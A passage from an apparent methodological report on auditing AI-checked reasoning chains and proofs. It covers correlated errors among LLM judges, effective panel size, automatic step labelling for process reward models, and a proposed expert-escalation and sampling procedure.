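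Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that current models' errors are far from independent. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, the two verifiers in the example would both be wrong in 4.9% of cases. About one agreed verdict in 19 would then be false, and a spot check of disagreements would miss all of these errors.

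Adding more judges helps only a little. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much evidence as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten open models, so the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with that correlation can't raise the effective number above 1 divided by the correlation, or about five. The three frontier models had a correlation of 0.56 and count as 1.4. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that a panel of 32 models gave only about two effective votes when judging how pairs of sentences relate.

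Neither study used proofs, but the ProofVerifier audit found the same problem with them. In one slice of rejected proofs, the five AI verdicts were unanimous on 18 of the proofs people checked, and people agreed with only half of those verdicts. In another slice, people agreed with four of 13 unanimous rejections. Nie and colleagues describe a paper on a conjecture in number theory in which OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. They also found that increasing a single model's votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve results on either of two test sets. Repeated votes better estimate the model's usual conclusion, but they can't correct a mistake it makes consistently.

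Researchers disagree about how much it helps to combine models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

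Weaker models can add useful variety. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority was right 91.5% of the time instead of 90.0%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3%. An auditor should therefore choose a panel by testing it on cases with known answers. When the panel is unanimous, the auditor can read less but should still read some.

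High overall agreement with people can also hide a model's weak spots. Chen and colleagues used expert labels to tune a prompt for classifying reasoning steps by kind, until the model's labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa fell to 0.59 when they gave each kind of step equal weight, because the model did poorly on rare kinds. Errors are rare in a collection of mostly sound chains, so high overall agreement could hide poor performance on them.

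### Labels made without people

Developers can also label steps without a judge. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, has a model finish a solution several times from each step. In its simplest version, a step counts as good if any of these solutions reaches the known answer. The method takes only computing time, but it needs a known answer, so it can't label the steps of a proof.

Another problem with these labels, *Hard2Verify* points out, is that reward models trained on them learn whether a step could lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. For example, dividing x² = 3x by x is an error because it loses the solution x = 0, but if the problem asks for the largest solution, the step still leads to the right answer, 3, and would count as good. The opposite mistake is common on hard problems. If a model succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts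 will fail 66% of the time, and the step would count as bad.

Alibaba's Qwen team raised these objections in a 2025 paper on the lessons of developing process reward models. The team found that models trained on such labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or an AI judge, so it kept only the examples on which this method and an AI judge agreed. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, their agreement is more informative than agreement between two AI judges. Even so, the 72-billion-parameter reward model that the team released scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *PROCESSBENCH* and only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Automatic labels can help to train a screen, but an auditor still needs expert labels on the kind of work being checked to measure how well the screen performs.

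### An escalation procedure

No published study tests a complete procedure for deciding when to send a chain to an expert. The following procedure combines the methods above, and an auditor should adjust its numbers after a pilot.

| What happens | Who reads the chain |
|---|---|
| The verifier flags an error | One expert checks the alleged error first, and reads the rest only if the error is not real |
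| Repeated runs or different verifiers disagree | One expert reads the whole chain, and a second joins if the first is unsure |
| Many other results depend on the chain, or acting on it would be hard to undo | Two experts read it independently, whatever the verifier's verdict |
| The chain comes from a new model, prompt or type of problem | Experts read at least 30 such chains before the screen passes any unread |
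| The verifier passes the chain and none of the above applies | An expert reads it only if it falls in the random sample |

The random sample has to come from all the chains that passed AI screening, including those on which every verifier was confident, because errors the verifiers share are most likely to be there. Experts should receive sampled and flagged chains mixed together and record their own verdict before seeing the verifier's.

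To decide how many passed chains to sample, the auditor divides 3 by the largest tolerable share of bad chains among them, then divides the result by the share of bad chains that experts catch. For a limit of 3% and experts who catch 70%, this gives 143 chains. In the GPT-5 example, reading them adds 357 hours to the 556 for flagged solutions. The total of 913 hours is a little over a third of the 2,500 needed to read everything. If chains arrive continuously, experts can read 12 a week and reach the same sample size in three months, as long as the model, the prompt and the type of problem stay the same.

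Planted errors give a faster warning, because running the screen on them takes no expert time once someone has prepared them. GPT-5 should miss about six in 100 bad solutions. If it misses 12 or more of 100 solutions with planted errors, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, the auditor should stop relying on it.

The sampled chains provide a second test. With six bad solutions among the 778 that passed, a sample of 100 should contain about one, so finding one doesn't suggest that the screen is failing. An expert should still work out why the verifier missed it and read more chains from the same slice. If the sample contains three or more, the auditor should suspend the screen, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the screen were working as expected. The suspension should cover a single slice if all the bad solutions came from it, and every slice otherwise.

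While the screen is suspended, either experts read every chain or the auditor accepts none. Someone also has to recheck the chains the screen has passed since its last clean test, as they would if a human checker failed a test. In the example, reading the other 678 passed solutions would take almost 1,700 hours, so it makes sense to hold back important results until the next test.
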